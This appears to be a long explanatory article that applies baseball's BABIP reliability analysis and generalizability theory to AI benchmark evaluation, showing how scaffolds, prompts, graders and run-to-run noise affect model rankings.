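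The published model doesn't adjust for parks or fielders, so a pitcher who spent years in Colorado could count as different from average because of his park. The percentages also don't show how big the differences are. Relievers scored higher on BABIP (84%) than on FIP (73%), which would be very odd if the percentage measured the strength of a skill.

### Can a pitcher's own record beat the league average?

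FanGraphs' *Hitting 'Em Where They Are* argues that, except for knuckleballers, a pitcher with real skill is probably close to retirement by the time there is enough data to identify it. Until then, it is better for forecasters to assume that he has an average BABIP.

Russell Carleton had argued against that assumption in Baseball Prospectus, using every ball in play from 1993 to 2012. He tried to predict whether each one would become a hit from the league's BABIP that year and the pitcher's BABIP on his most recent balls in play that season. When he used only the last 10 balls, the league's BABIP was four times as strong a predictor as the pitcher's. With the last 100, the pitcher's BABIP was the stronger predictor, and from about 150 onward the ratio was roughly 60 to 40 in its favor.

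That is a surprisingly short time, but the league average is a weak baseline. It is the same for every pitcher in a given year and changes little between years, so it can hardly explain why one ball becomes a hit and another doesn't. A pitcher's record can outperform it while containing very little information. The result doesn't mean that a forecaster should trust a pitcher's last 100 balls in play more than the average. Carleton cited an estimate that BABIP takes about 3,800 balls in play to become reliable, which is more than six full seasons.

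A pitcher's recent record also reflects his fielders. To separate their effects, Carleton used data from 1993 to 1999 on where each ball went. He estimated how often balls hit to those places became hits, then compared the predictive strength of the batter, the pitcher, the rest of the team's defense and the league average. For ground balls, the batter accounted for 47% of the predictive strength, the pitcher for 29%, the rest of the defense for 13% and the league average for 11%. The pitcher also mattered more than the defense on fly balls and line drives, and the batter mattered most on all three types, as McCracken had suspected.

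These are shares of what the four predictors could explain, and most of what happens to a single ball is still luck. The comparison may also favor the pitcher, because Carleton left the balls hit off that pitcher out of the defense's figure but seems to have included the ball he was predicting in the pitcher's own figure.

### What does the flight of the ball add?

Carleton's more promising idea was that BABIP mixes several skills. In 2012, about 71% of line drives that stayed in the park became hits, compared with 24% of ground balls and 13% of fly balls. Pitchers differ consistently in the kinds of contact they allow. Their share of ground balls had a year-to-year correlation of .81, higher than that of strikeouts. Between 2003 and 2012, a pitcher's BABIP had a correlation of only .193 with his BABIP the next year. When Carleton added the pitcher's strikeouts, walks and ground balls to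 the prediction, the correlation rose to .305, about the same as for home runs. Carleton fitted and tested the formula on the same seasons, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

In FanGraphs' *Sloan Analytics*, Rosenheck looked at how often starting pitchers from 2005 to 2011 got batters to hit pop-ups, which are easy catches, and how often batters made contact when they swung at pitches in the strike zone. Together, these two statistics explained 15% of the variance in the difference between a pitcher's BABIP and that of his team's other starters. Both tend to persist from year to year, so they can indicate some of a pitcher's skill before his BABIP does.

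More detailed data doesn't always reveal much skill, however. The Hardball Times sorted about 78,000 fly balls from 2007 and 2008 by direction. On fly balls that stayed in the park, batters hit .218 when they pulled the ball (a right-hander pulls it to left field) and .153 when they hit it to the opposite side. Pitchers would therefore gain a lot from preventing pulled fly balls. To see whether any of them could, the study split each pitcher's fly balls into two halves. In the first half, batters pulled 38.9% of fly balls against the fifth of pitchers with the highest rates and 13.7% against the fifth with the lowest. In the second half, they pulled 27.2% and 23.8% against the same two groups, so only about 15% of the difference lasted. Batters were much more consistent in how often they pulled fly balls.

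How hard a ball is hit matters as well as its direction, because a hard-hit ball is more likely to become a hit. Carleton credits Mike Fast with finding that pitchers have some control over how hard batters hit the ball. A more recent analysis, Pitcher List's *understanding babip pt 2 analyzing pitchers*, names the type and location of the pitch, along with the defense and the ballpark, as the four most reliable influences on BABIP apart from luck.

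The ballpark can have a large effect on BABIP. Pitcher List compared visiting batters' BABIP in each major-league park from 2023 to 2025 and found gaps of about 40 points between some parks. Dodger Stadium was among the lowest and Chase Field among the highest. Some of that gap must come from the home teams, though, since a visiting batter at Dodger Stadium always faces the Dodgers' pitchers and fielders.

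## How does a repeat correlation separate lasting ability from chance?

The correlation between two seasons of BABIP is low, yet pitchers differ in a real skill. One equation explains how both can be true:

observed score = lasting ability + chance

The repeat correlation comes from the theory of educational testing, which *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) traces to Charles Spearman's work in 1904. In that theory, a person's lasting ability is the average score he would get if he could repeat the measurement endlessly. Chance is the gap between that average and the score he got this time. Nobody can observe the two separately, but measuring a group twice lets researchers estimate how much each contributes to the differences in scores within the group.

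### From a correlation to a share of variance

Take a group of pitchers with two seasons each. A pitcher's ability, T, is the same in both seasons, but his luck, E, is different:

first season = T + E₁

second season = T + E₂

If luck (E) averages zero, is unrelated to ability (T), and doesn't carry over from one season to the next, then T is all that the two seasons have in common. Their covariance, which measures how far two sets of numbers rise and fall together, is therefore the variance of T. The variance within one season is the variance of T plus the variance of E.

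A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. If luck plays an equal part in both seasons, that product is the variance of one season, so:

correlation = variance of ability ÷ (variance of ability + variance of chance)

The right-hand side is the reliability, the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from lasting differences. It runs from 0, when the scores are all luck, to 1, when luck plays no part.

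A correlation of .20 therefore means that lasting differences account for 20% of the variance in one season's figures. Squaring the correlation gives a different quantity, the 4% of next season's variance that this season's figures can predict. This share is smaller because luck affects the figures in both seasons.

### How far to trust a .320 season

Suppose balls in play become hits 30% of the time and a pitcher allows 500 of them. The variance from chance is .3 × .7 ÷ 500 = .00042, which gives a standard deviation of .0205, or about 20 points of BABIP. If the correlation between seasons is .20 and everything that doesn't repeat is chance, then ability makes up 20% of the variance and chance 80%. The variance from ability is therefore a quarter of the variance from chance, or .000105, which gives a standard deviation of about .010.

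The same numbers show what to expect from a pitcher whose BABIP was .320. He was 20 points above average, and on average only a fifth of such a gap lasts:

.300 + .20 × (.320 − .300) = .304

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it moves an observed score toward the group average in proportion to the score's unreliability. TangoTiger used the same example in 2003 and rounded the answer to .305. The estimate is still uncertain. If abilities follow a bell curve, there is about a one in three chance that this pitcher is really better than average at preventing hits.

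As a pitcher's balls in play (*n*) increase, the variance from chance, .21 ÷ *n*, shrinks, while the variance from ability stays at .000105. The two are equal at 2,000 balls in play, which takes most starters more than three full seasons. For any *n*, the reliability is *n* ÷ (*n* + 2,000).

| Balls in play | Reliability | Best estimate for a pitcher at .320 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | .09 | .302 |
| 500 | .20 | .304 |
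| 2,000 | .50 | .310 |
| 3,800 | .66 | .313 |
| 10,000 | .83 | .317 |

The fourth row uses the number of balls in play that Carleton cited as enough for BABIP to become reliable. Such a number means little without a reliability threshold, since a reliability of .9 would require 18,000 balls in play.

### Reliability depends on who is compared

In the discussion that TangoTiger hosted, Erik Allen simulated 10,000 pitchers, each with 1,000 balls in play in each of two seasons. Each pitcher's chance of giving up a single was the same in both seasons. When every pitcher had a 20% chance, the correlation between seasons was about zero. It was .46 when the chances ranged from 18% to 22%, .77 when they ranged from 16% to 24%, and .93 when they ranged from 12% to 28%. The formula gives almost exactly these figures. The pitchers were equally consistent in every version, so the correlation rose only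 because they differed more from one another.

This matters for AI benchmarks because people compare very different groups of models. Suppose an evaluator gives each model its own 500 freshly drawn tasks and scores are near 50%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates the variance due to chance with the same formula as the baseball analysts. Here it is .5 × .5 ÷ 500 = .0005, or a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points.

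The spreads of ability in this table are illustrative, not measured.

| Models compared | Standard deviation of ability | Variance of ability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broad mix of weak and strong models | 15 percentage points | .0225 | .98 |
| Close rivals | 2 percentage points | .0004 | .44 |

The benchmark and the amount of luck are the same in both rows. A developer could truthfully report a reliability of .98 even though the benchmark would often put two leading models in the wrong order. Raising the reliability to .9 for the close rivals would take about 5,600 tasks. Lee and Harris note that reliability coefficients are sensitive to the group tested, while the standard error is much less so. That is a good reason to publish the standard error as well.

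The top-ranked model is also likely to have been lucky. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* makes this point for a benchmark with a reliability of .7, and luck plays a larger part when reliability is .44. If ten closely matched models take the test, the best score will typically be about 4.6 points above the group's average, but only about two of those points reflect ability.

Chance affects scores less near the top of the scale, but this doesn't necessarily make ability easier to separate from chance. At a score of 98% on 500 tasks, chance has a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, but the models may differ by even less. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of the online textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026), shows that a benchmark can have high reliability overall but almost none among the best models once even its hardest tasks are too easy for them.

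### What a low correlation leaves open

A correlation can be low even when lasting ability exists. Allen's simulated pitchers all had fixed abilities, but a narrow enough range of abilities would have brought their correlation close to zero. Measuring each pitcher over fewer batters also lowers the correlation. In TangoTiger's data, the correlation for BABIP was .20 among pitchers who faced at least 500 batters in both seasons, and .15 when he lowered the minimum to 250.

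A better test is to compare the correlation with the highest value it could have reached. Allen took the 12 points of variation in BABIP that luck couldn't explain and simulated two seasons in which all 12 came from the pitcher and never changed. The correlation was .24 when every pitcher had 430 balls in play, and .21 with a realistic mix of workloads. The actual correlation of .15 is most of what was possible, though it is far below the .7 or so for strikeouts. Some shortfall would be expected, because fielders and parks account for some of the 12 points.

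Ability can also change between measurements. FJM, another contributor, pointed out that even with large differences between pitchers, the correlation would be low if each pitcher's skill varied a lot from year to year. Two seasons of results aren't enough to tell this apart from a narrow range of stable skill. TangoTiger suggested talking about the persistence of a statistic instead of the ability behind it, which is safer because the correlation measures persistence.

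The number of pitchers doesn't change the expected correlation, but it does change how far a particular result may fall from it. If there is no relationship, a sample of 60 pitchers will typically give a correlation about .13 away from zero, and a sample of ten AI models will typically give one about .33 away. A study of a few leading models could therefore find a sizable correlation, or none, by chance.

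### Repeated runs and shared tasks

So far, chance has been a single quantity. For AI scores, Miller splits it in two. One part comes from which tasks happened to be on the test, because another equally good set might have suited the model better or worse. The other comes from the model's answers, which can differ each time it attempts a task. If the model attempts every task *K* times and the evaluator averages the results, the variance of its score is:

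(variance between tasks + average variance between answers ÷ *K*) ÷ number of tasks

More attempts per task reduce only the second part, the variance between answers to the same task. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks. The variance between tasks is then 1/12, and the average variance between answers is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds.

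Giving all the models the same tasks also helps. If the test happens to be easy, every score rises, but the differences between models change much less. The benefit is greater when the same tasks tend to be hard for all the models. Miller considers two models whose chances of success have a correlation of .5 across tasks, with no randomness in their answers. He says comparing them task by task reduces the variance of the difference by a third, but his figures give a half.

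Under these assumptions, the table gives the reliability of a 500-task benchmark for the close rivals, whose abilities have a standard deviation of two percentage points.

| Attempts per task | Each model gets different tasks | All models get the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .44 | .49 |
| 4 | .62 | .71 |
| Very many | .71 | .83 |

Real evaluations follow a similar pattern. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models on many benchmarks and found that, when models share the same tasks, chance variation in their answers usually affects the comparison more than the choice of tasks does. One of the benchmarks is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If each model attempts each problem once and their results are not compared problem by problem, Wang estimated that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically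 significant. Either comparing results by problem or averaging many attempts lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

A model can attempt the same task a thousand times from a fresh start, so AI evaluators can reduce the effect of luck in ways that McCracken could not. A pitcher can't face the same 500 batters again with no memory of the first time, and no two pitchers face the same set of batters.

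Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how freely it varies its choice of words, to make its answers less random. At a lower temperature, a model that got one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another right 40% of the time may always get the first right and the second wrong. Its answers to each question stop varying, but its results differ more between questions. In Miller's example, the variance between tasks triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra attempts can't reduce it. Wang found much the same on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where lowering the temperature changed how much each of the two kinds of luck contributed but left the total about the same.

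The number of tasks can also be misleading. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to miss several of its questions. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error tripled, as if the test had about 1,000 unrelated questions.

### What a high correlation leaves open

In the derivation, T is whatever stays the same for a pitcher or a model across both measurements, whether or not it is a skill. For a pitcher who stays in Colorado, T includes the effect of the thin air. Lee and Harris explain that a stable bias counts toward the variance of lasting ability and so raises the reliability.

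Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* gives a hypothetical example of a coding benchmark built from problems on a popular tutorial site, where the models that score highest are those that trained on the site. The ranking barely changes from one run to the next because it consistently measures memory of the published solutions. The top-scoring models may be no better than their rivals at writing new programs.

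Even without memorization, running the same tasks twice makes results look more repeatable than they are. If a set of tasks happens to suit one model, it will suit that model again in the second run, so this luck counts as ability. For the close rivals with one attempt per task, the correlation between two runs would be about .59 on the same tasks, compared with .49 if the second run used new tasks.

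Error bars can hide the same mistake. Wang criticizes the confidence intervals for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work with fewer than 100 tasks, because they reflect only the variation between runs. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. Both results are correct, but a buyer choosing a model for new work needs the second result.

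Educational testers call the correlation between scores when people take the same test twice a coefficient of stability, and the correlation between scores on two versions taken the same day a coefficient of equivalence. The correlation between different versions taken on different days is usually lower, because both the version and the day have changed. Lee and Harris say that no definition of a repeat is right for every purpose, and that investigators should vary whatever they want their conclusions to hold across.

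If both runs of an AI benchmark use the same scaffold, any advantage the scaffold gives a particular model is part of T. The correlation could be .98 even if another scaffold would reverse the models' ranking.

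## What would the same test look like for AI models?

An evaluator copying McCracken's test for AI models has to change the scaffold, the prompt and the grader between measurements. The evaluator also has to change each one separately to learn which of them matters.

An evaluator can run almost any model in almost any scaffold. Baseball researchers never had that option, because no league has put every pitcher in front of every team's fielders. Tippett and Tango therefore had to estimate the fielders' share of the results indirectly.

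### Dividing up the error

The repeat correlation treats all variation that doesn't repeat as chance error. Generalizability theory, a statistical method from educational testing, divides that error among its sources, as Brennan (2003) explains in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues first described the method in full in a 1972 book. In this theory, a facet is any condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the rater or the version of the test.

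The theory also replaces lasting ability with a more explicit quantity, the average score a person would get over all the conditions the researcher would have accepted. For a model, that would be its average score over every scaffold, prompt and grader a competent evaluator might have chosen.

*Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) illustrates the method with a study of disaster survivors. Two interviewers each questioned the same 20 people, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The variance from lasting differences between survivors was 1.84. The interaction between survivors and interviewers was almost as large, at 1.82, which means that who seemed more anxious depended on the interviewer. The raters mostly agreed, and their interaction with survivors was only 0.27.

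With one interviewer and one rater, the reliability was .33. Even an unlimited number of raters couldn't have raised it above .50 with one interviewer, because that interviewer's view of each survivor would still have affected every rating. With two interviewers and two raters, the reliability was .56.

Researchers first run a generalizability study to measure all the sources of variance at once. They then use the results in a decision study to predict how reliable other designs would be.

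### Running every combination

For AI models, the first stage could work like this:

1. Choose the models to compare, a fixed set of tasks, and several reasonable scaffolds, prompts and graders.
2. Run every model on every task in every combination of scaffold and prompt.
3. Repeat each run several times from a fresh start.
4. Have every grader mark every output.
5. Average each model's results over the tasks, and divide the variance in scores among the models, the facets, their interactions and run-to-run noise.

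Statisticians call it a crossed design when every model is tested under every condition. If each developer instead tests its own model in its own scaffold, nobody can tell whether a high score comes from the model or the scaffold.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) carried out the scaffold part of this design in *MedicalHarness*. They ran five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs. They kept the model files, the serving software, the amount of text a model could take in and the one-hour time limit the same throughout, so that changing the scaffold changed nothing else. They did not vary the prompts or graders separately.

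Separating prompts from scaffolds takes care because a scaffold comes with its own instructions. The simplest rule is to count those instructions as part of the scaffold and reword only the task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) instead counts different scaffolds as different prompts. That works for estimating total error, but it can't show whether the wording or the software caused it. The paper's conditions for rewording are more useful here. Every version must keep the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method, since otherwise the new prompt may be a different test.

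The repeated runs are essential because a single lucky run can't be distinguished from a good match between model and scaffold. Each repeat also has to generate a new response. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) asked model graders to mark the same answers again, but the service he used returned a stored copy of the earlier response 99.8% of the time. The graders would have appeared perfectly consistent if he hadn't noticed.

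A full design is expensive. Testing ten models with four scaffolds, two prompts and three repeats takes 240 runs of the whole benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,800, and 240 runs at that price would cost about $4.5 million. Most benchmarks are far cheaper, and extra graders add little to the cost because they can mark saved outputs. Messing recommends starting with a small crossed pilot, and found in one case that a pilot led to the same broad advice as a study eight times as large.

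### When does a scaffold change the ranking?

Suppose two models run in three scaffolds and get these scores:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Scaffold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 70% | 64% |
| Model B | 55% | 65% | 71% |

Scaffolds 2 and 3 both raise the average score by 10 points compared with Scaffold 1. Scaffold 2 raises each model's score by 10, so A still leads by 5. Scaffold 3 raises A's score by 4 and B's by 16, which puts B ahead. The effect shared by all models is the scaffold's main effect, and it cancels out when an evaluator compares models. The part that differs between models is the interaction between model and scaffold, and only this part can change the ranking.

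Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, point out that the main effect cancels only if the models run under the same conditions. If model A runs in Scaffold 1 and model B in Scaffold 2, B wins 65% to 60% purely because of its scaffold.

A scaffold's average effect on scores can hide large differences between models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested a scaffold that breaks a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and merges the answers. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average change for these two models was a gain of one point.

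To calculate the interaction for one pairing, an evaluator takes the model's score in that scaffold, subtracts the model's average and the scaffold's average, and adds the overall average. The result measures the model's fit with the scaffold relative to the other models in the study, so it depends on which models those are. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models and seven scaffolds, leaving out one model cut the interaction for a different model in a scaffold called Goose from 4.62 points to 1.92.

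Some interactions don't change the ranking. If a scaffold multiplied every model's odds of success by four, a model at 50% would rise to 80%, and one at 80% would rise to 94%. The first would gain 30 points and the second 14, but they would stay in the same order. This could explain some of the unequal gains on ARC-AGI-3. Hardy and colleagues avoid the problem by analyzing the logarithm of the odds, although their results then don't convert simply into the percentages that leaderboards publish.

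### A worked example

Suppose a crossed study produced the following variances, in squared percentage points. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the tasks stay the same throughout and that there are no higher-order interactions.

| Source | Variance | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 36 | 6 |
| Model by scaffold | 25 | 5 |
| Model by grader | 9 | 3 |
| Model by prompt | 4 | 2 |
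| Run-to-run noise | 6 | 2.4 |

If every model runs once, in the same scaffold, with the same prompt and grader, the reliability of the ranking is:

36 ÷ (36 + 25 + 9 + 4 + 6) = 36 ÷ 80 = .45

A decision study predicts what happens under other designs by dividing each source of error by the number of conditions it is averaged over.

| Design | Model variance + error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One set-up, one run | 36 + 25 + 9 + 4 + 6 | .45 |
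| One set-up, unlimited reruns | 36 + 25 + 9 + 4 | .49 |
| Four scaffolds, one prompt, one grader | 36 + 6.25 + 9 + 4 + 1.5 | .63 |
| Four scaffolds, two prompts, three graders | 36 + 6.25 + 3 + 2 + 0.25 | .76 |

Unlimited reruns barely raise reliability because noise was a small part of the problem. Adding three scaffolds raises it much more. With only one scaffold, reliability can't exceed 36 ÷ 61, or .59, even with unlimited prompts, graders and reruns. Anand derives the same kind of ceiling for benchmarks graded by a single model, where adding tasks can't make up for having only one grader.

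The last row assumes a separate run for each of the 24 combinations. If the three graders mark the same eight outputs instead, the noise term rises from 0.25 to 0.75 and the reliability is .75. This requires two thirds fewer runs and barely lowers the reliability.

An evaluator could copy McCracken's test by measuring many models twice and correlating the two sets of scores. The same variances also predict that correlation.

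| What changes between the two runs | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | .93 |
| Prompt | .88 |
| Grader | .81 |
| Scaffold | .61 |
| Scaffold, prompt and grader | .45 |

A developer who only reran the benchmark in the same set-up would see the .93 and miss the .45.

For close rivals with a standard deviation of two points, as in the earlier example, the reliability in one set-up would fall from .45 to .08 if the other variances stayed the same.

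### Ranking models or ranking systems?

A company buying a finished coding assistant wants the best system, whether its performance comes from the model or the scaffold. If the model works unusually well with its scaffold, that benefit is part of what the company is paying for.

Suppose some scaffolds are better than others for every model, with a variance of 16. If we are measuring systems, this 16 counts as real differences between them, as does the 25 for the interaction between model and scaffold. Adding the 36 for models gives 77. The remaining variance is error, with 9 for graders, 4 for prompts and 6 for noise, which adds up to 19. The reliability is therefore 77 ÷ 96, or .80.

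Scaffold variance is therefore signal for ranking systems and error for ranking models. Hardy and colleagues found the same contrast in real data from nine benchmarks. Reliability was at least .93 on every benchmark for ranking systems, but ranged from .15 to .84 for ranking models.

An evaluator can also choose a single scaffold and make claims only about that one, which generalizability theory calls fixing a facet. In Brennan's example, a writing test with three essay questions and two raters has a reliability of .74 if the results are meant to apply to other essay questions, and .88 if they apply only to those three. The test is the same in both cases, and its reliability is higher in the second because the claim is narrower. ARC Prize's Standard scaffold supports a similarly narrow claim about which model does best in that scaffold.

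Sometimes the score itself matters more than the ranking, as when a company promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50%. A scaffold that lifts every model equally could then push all of them over the line, so its main effect counts as error. Assuming that graders and prompts have no main effects, the invented variances give four different answers:

| Question | Signal | Error | Reliability in one set-up |
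|---|---|---|---|
| Which system is best? | 77 | 19 | .80 |
| Which model is best in this scaffold? | 61 | 19 | .76 |
| Which model is best across scaffolds? | 36 | 44 | .45 |
| How high does a model score across scaffolds? | 36 | 60 | .38 |

A model can also be the rater rather than the thing measured. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate school lessons and compared the ratings with how much the students learned. To find out where the errors came from, they treated the choice of model as one more facet.

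### What would count as a DIPS-like finding?

McCracken found a contrast between two parts of a pitcher's record, strikeouts and hits on balls in play. A single reliability figure for a whole benchmark, whether .45 or .95, can't show such a contrast. The evaluator would have to divide each model's record into parts and calculate reliability separately for each part.

The parts could be different kinds of task, or different steps in completing one. Wang and colleagues, for example, recorded how often a system gave any answer separately from its score on the questions that every scaffold answered. The answer rate seems more likely to depend on the scaffold, which may run out of time or fail to submit the model's work.

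The result would resemble DIPS if the differences between models on one part persisted across scaffolds while those on another mostly disappeared. The baseline should be a rerun in the same scaffold, which *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) uses. Suppose reruns correlate at .90 for both parts, but changing the scaffold lowers the correlation to .85 for one and .15 for the other. The first part would behave like strikeouts and the second somewhat like hits on balls in play. The resemblance would be incomplete because most of the variation in BABIP over a season is luck, whereas evaluators can average out luck in benchmark scores by rerunning the models.

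Two results would count against the idea. If every part of the score persisted equally well, a model's ordinary score would already predict its ranking in other scaffolds and would need no correction. If no part persisted, evaluators would have no equivalent of the strikeout from which to build a better statistic, and they could only rank systems.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) provides some evidence for the first of these. Across many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst of eight models was 5.2 times as wide as the gap between the best and worst of four scaffolds. Having twice as many models as scaffolds would tend to widen the gap between models, but only by a factor of about 1.4. The bigger limitation is that the analysis compares averages and has no term for the interaction between model and scaffold. It shows that models affect scores more than scaffolds do overall,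 but closely matched models could still often change rank from one scaffold to another.

### What public leaderboards leave out

Public leaderboards hold a lot of data, but most of it isn't crossed. Hardy and colleagues analyzed nearly 30,000 task results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Princeton researchers run. The leaderboard covers 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. But each benchmark uses only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark each.

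Individual benchmarks also have many gaps. For USACO, a set of programming contest problems, the leaderboard lists 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 of the 26 possible pairings, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. On the leaderboard's version of SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, only two of 24 models did. Such data provide almost no direct evidence of whether changing the scaffold would reorder the models. Hardy and colleagues fill some of the gaps with a statistical model that uses information from other benchmarks, which is reasonable if models and scaffolds interact in roughly similar ways on all of them.

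The leaderboard also has few repeated runs of the same model, scaffold and task, and no repeated grading. Hardy and colleagues therefore had to combine run-to-run noise, inconsistent grading and the most complicated interactions into a single error term. Their estimates still work for ranking models, because all three count as error there, but an evaluator can't tell from them whether more runs or better graders would reduce the error.

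A small grid would give imprecise answers even if it were complete. With ten models, an estimate of the variance between them is typically off by nearly half, even if each model's score contains no error. Shavelson and Webb note that in a crossed design, this variance tends to be harder to estimate than the variance from error, although it is the one researchers care about most. Gringras tested six models directly and in three scaffolds on four safety benchmarks, with more than 60,000 scored answers. He estimated the reliability of a combined safety score at .25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to .88.

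## Do scores persist when the prompt, answer format or grader changes?

Nobody seems to have published a fully crossed study of scaffolds, prompts and graders, but several experiments from 2025 and 2026 varied one or two of these and reported results for each model. They give a rough idea of which changes raise or lower all models' scores together and which change the models' ranking.

### Rewording and damaging the prompt

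In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from well-known benchmarks in ways meant to leave the right answers unchanged. They added typos, split and merged words, put quotation marks or blank lines around the text, inserted personas or emotional phrases, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. To check the riskiest alterations, they had another model examine 2,400 altered questions. It judged that 99.8% still contained everything needed to answer them, and its judgments mostly matched those of human annotators on a smaller sample.

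The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most damaging alteration of each kind, compared with the original questions. The figures are averages over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
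| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Damaged words lowered every model's score by between 6.5 and 9.4 points, so most of that drop is a main effect, shared across models. Padding lowered GPT-5's score by less than a point and Llama 3.1 8B's by more than 21, so there is a large interaction between padding and model.

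The rankings of the six open-weight models fit this pattern. When the prompts contained no worked examples, the average rank correlation with the original order was .87 to .91 for split words or extra spaces around punctuation, but only .63 to .67 for padding with quotation marks or new lines.

A single change altered the order of the six models in 63% of cases. This figure makes the rankings look less stable than they are, because a swap between two adjacent models counts as a change but still leaves a rank correlation of .94. The study ran each version only once, so it can't show how often rerunning the same prompt would have changed the order.

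### What does "half the variance" mean?

Romanou and colleagues also divided the variance in each model's right and wrong answers into three parts:

variance = differences between questions + differences between versions of a question + differences between runs of the same version

The first part is item difficulty, the second is prompt sensitivity, and the third is variation between identical runs. With only one run per version, they couldn't estimate the third part, so they assumed it was close to zero and called their figure for prompt sensitivity an upper bound. The third part may be larger than they assumed. Messing cites work in which scores from identical runs had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points, even at temperature zero.

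Prompt sensitivity accounted for roughly half the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares describe variance in individual answers. They don't measure how much the benchmark score changes between prompts. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right in every version of a test, so the total variance is .8 × .2 = .16. If it always gets the same questions right, prompt sensitivity is zero. If it always gets half the questions right and gets each of the others right in 60% of versions, prompt sensitivity accounts for .12 ÷ .16, or 75%, of the variance.

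A model's answers to single questions can be very sensitive to wording while its overall score stays steady, because the gains and losses cancel. The rank correlations are more useful for comparing models.

### Is the model sensitive, or is the grader rigid?

In *Brittlebench*, the grader read a multiple-choice answer only if the model put it between two required tags. A model that chose the right option but omitted the tags would have been marked wrong. Some of the apparent prompt sensitivity could therefore come from the grading.

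In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompts. They compared rigid automatic scoring with a model grader, which was given the question and the correct answer and decided whether the response matched. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts under rigid scoring. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points with rigid scoring and half a point with the model grader.

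Rankings also became steadier. The table gives the average rank correlation between prompts, with the same models in both columns.

| Benchmark | Models | Rigid scoring | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | .30 | .92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | .42 | .74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | .15 | .50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | .59 | .87 |
| MATH | 7 | .96 | .96 |

The first three rows overstate the effect of grading. On those benchmarks, rigid scoring ignored what the model wrote and took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, so the two columns also differ in how the model answered. NarrativeQA is a cleaner comparison because both methods marked written answers, and the improvement there was still large. On MATH, the model grader did no better than the rules, because the rules already recognized equivalent mathematical expressions.

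The GPQA correlation also depends on which models are compared. With the model grader, it was .50 for four small open-weight models and .90 with three commercial models added, presumably because the wider group is easier to rank.

Hua and colleagues then had people mark answers by hand. For each benchmark, they took 50 questions and one model's answers under all 12 prompts. Across the six benchmarks, 73% of questions got the same mark, right or wrong, under every prompt, but on GPQA Diamond only 52% did. Wording therefore changes some answers, even when a person marks them. For Gemma 2, the mark changed at least once on 14% of the sampled ARC-Challenge questions, although its score on the full benchmark hardly moved.

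No study seems to have regraded a capability benchmark by hand for many models. This study comes closest, but it covers only one model per benchmark, so it can't show whether hand grading would change a ranking.

Messing found that wording had little effect on scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Average accuracy was between 83.9% and 85.3% under four wordings, and prompts accounted for 2.7% of the error variance in the average score. Romanou and colleagues attributed more than half of the variance on the same benchmark to prompts, but they counted changes in individual answers and altered the prompts with typos and padding as well as paraphrases.

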